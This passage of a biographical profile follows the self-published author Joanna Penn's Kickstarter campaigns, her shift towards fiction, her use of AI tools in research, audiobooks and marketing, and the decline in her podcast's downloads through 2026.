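She finally did so in early 2023 with *Pilgrimage*, a memoir about walking three ancient routes alone, including the Camino de Santiago. The book had taken her three years and dealt with some dark times in her life. She wanted a hardback with colour photographs and silver foil, which she had never made before. She spent most of Christmas and New Year getting everything ready. Penn (2026) recalled that she cut her target from £5,000 to £1,000 the night before the launch because she had written a book on marketing and would have been mortified to fail. The campaign passed £1,000 within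 minutes and reached £5,000 within a day.

The average Kickstarter order was £37.24, which Penn said was at least four times what she might have made from a sale through the big retailers. The comparison overstates Kickstarter's advantage, because she still had to pay for printing and postage. But she says she makes more profit this way than from the print-on-demand services that supply the retailers.

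*Pilgrimage* won the non-fiction and memoir category of the Selfie Awards, which are for self-published books, at the London Book Fair in March 2024, according to the timeline on Penn's website. Her podcast biography described her as an "award-nominated" thriller author in December 2023 and an "award-winning" one two years later. The prize probably explains the change, although it was for a memoir.

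### The change of business

In December 2023, fifteen years after her first post on The Creative Penn, Penn (2023) announced that she planned to reverse how she split her time, which had been 75% working as Joanna Penn and 25% as J.F. Penn. She would write no new how-to books for authors, and she would close her self-paced online courses during 2024 and teach through live webinars and talks. She would release new books on Kickstarter or in her own shops before selling them through Amazon and other retailers. She also wanted to make better printed books, and to work with AI tools where she had previously worked alone.

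Many of her reasons were commercial. Publishers, retailers and authors had spent 15 years pushing down the price of fiction, subscription services paid authors less each year, and advertising cost more. She expected generative AI to crowd the market further, especially for ebooks. A handsome hardback sells for much more than an ebook and would set her apart from people who publish only digitally. Penn owns shares in Amazon and Apple and wants them to do well, but she argued that it isn't a retailer's job to make money for authors.

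In the same episode, Penn said that non-fiction had suffered less than fiction, because its readers will pay more for an ebook and often buy several editions. She was nevertheless moving her time towards fiction, partly for personal reasons: she had a queue of stories she wanted to write, and she thought other people were now giving authors plenty of good advice.

The change was slow. In September 2024, Penn (2024) wrote that shifting an author's brand takes time, but that her fiction side was "(finally) running". In January 2026 she said she had "stepped partially into" each part of the plan. A book about Gothic cathedrals, which she had hoped to launch on Kickstarter in 2024, was still in note form, at tens of thousands of words. Her decision to write no new guides lasted only about two years. By then she was planning one on short stories and said she had ideas for many more.

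The change had not raised her income from books either. Penn reported that this income was staying about the same even as she added new titles, and concluded that she needed to do more marketing, a resolution she had also made a year earlier but not kept.

### What the campaigns raised

By April 2026 Penn had run six Kickstarter campaigns, which raised a total of £105,868, or just over $140,000. *Writing the Shadow*, a guide to using one's darker side in writing, raised more than £36,000, about a third of the total. *Death Valley*, a survival thriller, raised £10,794 from 231 backers in April 2025. *The Buried and the Drowned*, a short story collection, raised the least, with just under £8,000 from 206 backers in September 2025.

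Penn said the gap did not surprise her, given how different the audiences are. Still, after her most successful campaign, she decided to stop writing that kind of book. The totals are pledges, not profit, although she can keep selling each book afterwards.

Her seventh campaign was for *Bones of the Deep*, a thriller based on her 1999 voyage in the South Pacific. In the novel, the ship is secretly carrying the stolen skeleton of a merfolk saint, and the merfolk come to take it back. The campaign raised £8,451 from 192 backers, according to *Bones of the Deep. A Thriller*, a page on the crowdfunding tracker PledgeBox. This was more than eight times her £1,000 target, but less than half the average of her first six campaigns. Her two email lists together have about 60,000 subscribers, so only a tiny fraction of them can have backed it.

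She had decided to put much less energy into marketing this time. *Bones of the Deep* and its audiobook were finished before the launch, so she could deliver quickly, and she no longer felt nervous. She likes earning a lump sum from a short campaign and then being able to stop promoting the book. But the campaign had fewer than 200 backers, so the book depended on later sales through her own shops and the retailers, where she planned to release it by the summer. She has published no figures for those sales.

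### *Blood Vintage* and the major publishers

Penn departed from the plan once, for *Blood Vintage*, a folk horror novel set at a vineyard in Somerset, her home county. She sold a special hardback through Kickstarter in October 2024. She then let an agent offer the book to major publishers in the United States and Britain instead of publishing the other editions herself. She ruled out small presses because she could do everything they do.

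She was better placed than in 2008 because she had an agent, a record of sales and a finished product, yet she waited much longer. A few publishers sent what she called "lovely rejections", but most never replied. After nine months she set a time limit, and then took the book back. The nine-month figure comes from an account she wrote in September, closer to the event. In her review of the year, Penn (2025) called it "a year on submission", which may include the time she took to get the book into the shops.

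She was selling the ebook and print editions from her own shop by September 2025 and set 15 October as the release date elsewhere. She said the slow process of seeking a publisher might not suit her, at least for this book, but she intended to try again with a more mainstream thriller. She lost some months of sales by trying. The rejections are weak evidence about the novel's quality, since most publishers gave no reason.

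### From AlphaGo to the AI-Assisted Artisan Author

Penn dates her serious interest in AI to March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. On 1 July 2019 she released a podcast episode about the decade ahead, *9 Ways That Artificial Intelligence (AI) Will Disrupt Authors* (2019). She thought the disruption of publishing had not even started, though some people believed that ebooks, print-on-demand and online advertising had already disrupted it. The next month she discussed the subject with Orna Ross, founder of the Alliance of Independent Authors (ALLi), in ALLi's *Artificial Intelligence and the Indie Author* (2019).

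This was more than three years before ChatGPT, and few people who advised authors were talking about AI. Yaro Starak, whose course had taught her to blog, wrote on Yaro.blog that her move into AI surprised him. In November 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3, an early model that could write fluent text, she encouraged authors to play with AI as a "co-creator" (The Creative Penn, 2020). In July 2023 she reviewed her nine predictions with Nick Thacker, another thriller writer, and found that most were coming true faster than she had expected.

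By the end of that year she was calling herself an AI-Assisted Artisan Author, meaning a writer who uses AI tools for support while keeping the creative work personal. She described ChatGPT and Claude as "creative co-pilots" and said she laughed more and had more ideas when working with them.

Penn uses AI every day, most eagerly for research. She has asked it for long reports on the merfolk myths of the South Pacific and on how Gothic architecture affected sacred music. She had dropped the idea of a cathedral photo book because getting permission for the pictures was painful, but then used ChatGPT to find contacts at all the cathedrals and draft a letter to them. For *Death Valley* she used AI to make the cover background, the endpapers and a video trailer. She fills in the AI disclosure section of each Kickstarter page and invites other authors to copy her wording.

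The audiobooks of *Death Valley* and *Blood Vintage* use a clone of Penn's voice, made with ElevenLabs software. She said it took some getting used to, but that she now loves it. For *Catacomb*, a thriller set under Edinburgh, she chose a synthetic male voice. She still reads her memoir, her short stories and almost all her non-fiction herself.

AI has disappointed her in marketing. She wants to give an assistant a finished book and a budget and have it sell the book. At the end of 2025 she said no such tool existed, and that she had no interest in combining several. Four months later she was planning to have Claude set up and run her Facebook and Instagram advertisements for *Bones of the Deep*, which would be a step towards what she wants. She also planned to try AI translation in 2026. A human translator costs thousands for each book, and the translations she had paid for herself had taken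 years to make a small profit.

Penn does not want AI to write entire books for her. "There's no fun in that for me," she wrote in January 2026, and no transformation either. She values writing largely for how it changes the writer, which someone who only presses a button misses. She is explaining why she writes, and does not claim to judge whether such books are worth buying. One novelist similarly commented on her review of 2025 that AI was a great help with editing and plotting, but that letting it write the book would take away the enjoyment.

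Other authors object to much more than that. Penn has written that by the summer of 2025 she was "sick of the drama in the author community over AI". She now shares most of her material on AI with paying supporters on Patreon, a membership site where, she says, even a small fee keeps out "the haters". These remarks show that she found the argument tiring, but she names no critic and quotes no criticism of herself, so they don't establish that authors had turned against her.

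### Chatbots and how-to advice

AI also threatened the advice business that had made Penn's name. An author can now ask a chatbot how to publish a particular book, show it a screenshot of the form, and get help with each field, which Penn's guides can't provide. She had already wondered whether her advice was still useful when thousands of other authors were offering theirs, and she wondered the same thing after ChatGPT appeared.

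In January 2026 she responded by presenting her work as "transformation" instead of information. She took the term from *The Transformation Economy*, a forthcoming book by the business writer B. Joseph Pine II. She described four changes that she had been through and could help others make. A person who doesn't feel creative finishes a first book, a hesitant writer gains confidence, an author learns to run a business, and someone afraid of AI learns to use it.

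Penn acknowledged that her content was "basically the same" and that only the framing had changed. The new label is therefore mostly marketing, but it makes some sense. A chatbot can explain how to upload a file, but people who have followed Penn for years may value her company and her example of leaving a job to write as much as her instructions. She was also adding more live sessions, where they could talk to her. By the end of 2025 she had almost 1,400 Patreon members paying roughly the price of a coffee or two a month.

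### A master's degree and a move to Wednesdays

In September 2025 Penn began a master's degree in Death, Religion and Culture at the University of Winchester, studying online and full-time. She was 50, felt jaded about publishing and wanted something new to think about. She found the course by asking ChatGPT to look for ones that would suit her. An essay for the degree on how museums treat human remains gave her part of the plot of *Bones of the Deep*. She planned to write her dissertation on AI and death and to finish in September 2026, which also marked 15 years since she became a full-time writer. It is unclear whether she finished the degree or published her usual anniversary review that month.

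The course took time from the podcast. Penn had planned to cut her interviews to one a fortnight in 2026, and at one point again considered ending the show. In July she moved it from Mondays to Wednesdays instead. Penn explained in *Why The Podcast Is Moving To Wednesdays* that she had been recording at weekends, when she had energy in the mornings and the house was quieter. The new day let her prepare on Mondays and Tuesdays. She kept the show because it supports the rest of her business and reaches more people than her books do. She was also finishing a trailer for *Cathedral Zero*, a science-fiction film she planned to enter for the Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million competition for what Fortune (2026) calls "optimistic sci-fi".

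The podcast had 3.2 million downloads in its first ten years, to March 2019, or about 0.3 million a year. Downloads then averaged about 1.3 million a year, bringing the total to 9.3 million by December 2023. Since then they have averaged less than 0.6 million a year, and the total was 10,768,889 by 15 July 2026, according to The Creative Penn.

The most recent figures are lower still. Penn's site listed a total of 10,725,363 downloads on 8 June 2026, and the podcast gained about 43,500 in the next five weeks, a rate of about 430,000 a year. According to the site, an episode gets over 8,000 downloads in its first week and between 10,000 and 25,000 overall. The first-week figure fits the recent totals, but few new episodes can be getting near 25,000. The audience seems to have shrunk from its peak, although five weeks in summer is a short period and the count probably leaves out people who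 listen on YouTube.

Penn's podcast is still large for one about writing. Buzzsprout, a podcast hosting company, puts a show in its top 1% if an episode gets 4,351 downloads in a week, and Penn's gets nearly twice that. Six companies that sell services to authors sponsor it regularly.

### Penn and the Alliance of Independent Authors

Penn still broadcasts with Orna Ross for ALLi, as she did in 2019. Their March 2026 episode covered that month's London Book Fair, where ALLi held its first Indie Author Lab, a full day of help for self-publishing writers, and introduced its own bookshop. Penn had expected to speak at ALLi's event there. The episode description, reproduced in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of joanna penn*, calls 2026 a "genuine turning point" for self-publishers at the fair. Ross runs ALLi and Penn advises it, so both had a stake in the event they were judging.

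The two also discussed what authors need now that advice is plentiful, and suggested that judging what suits a particular writer may matter more than any single tip. Penn had reached a similar view about her own work. She turned down most other invitations for 2026 to make time for her degree, and planned to return to speaking in 2027.
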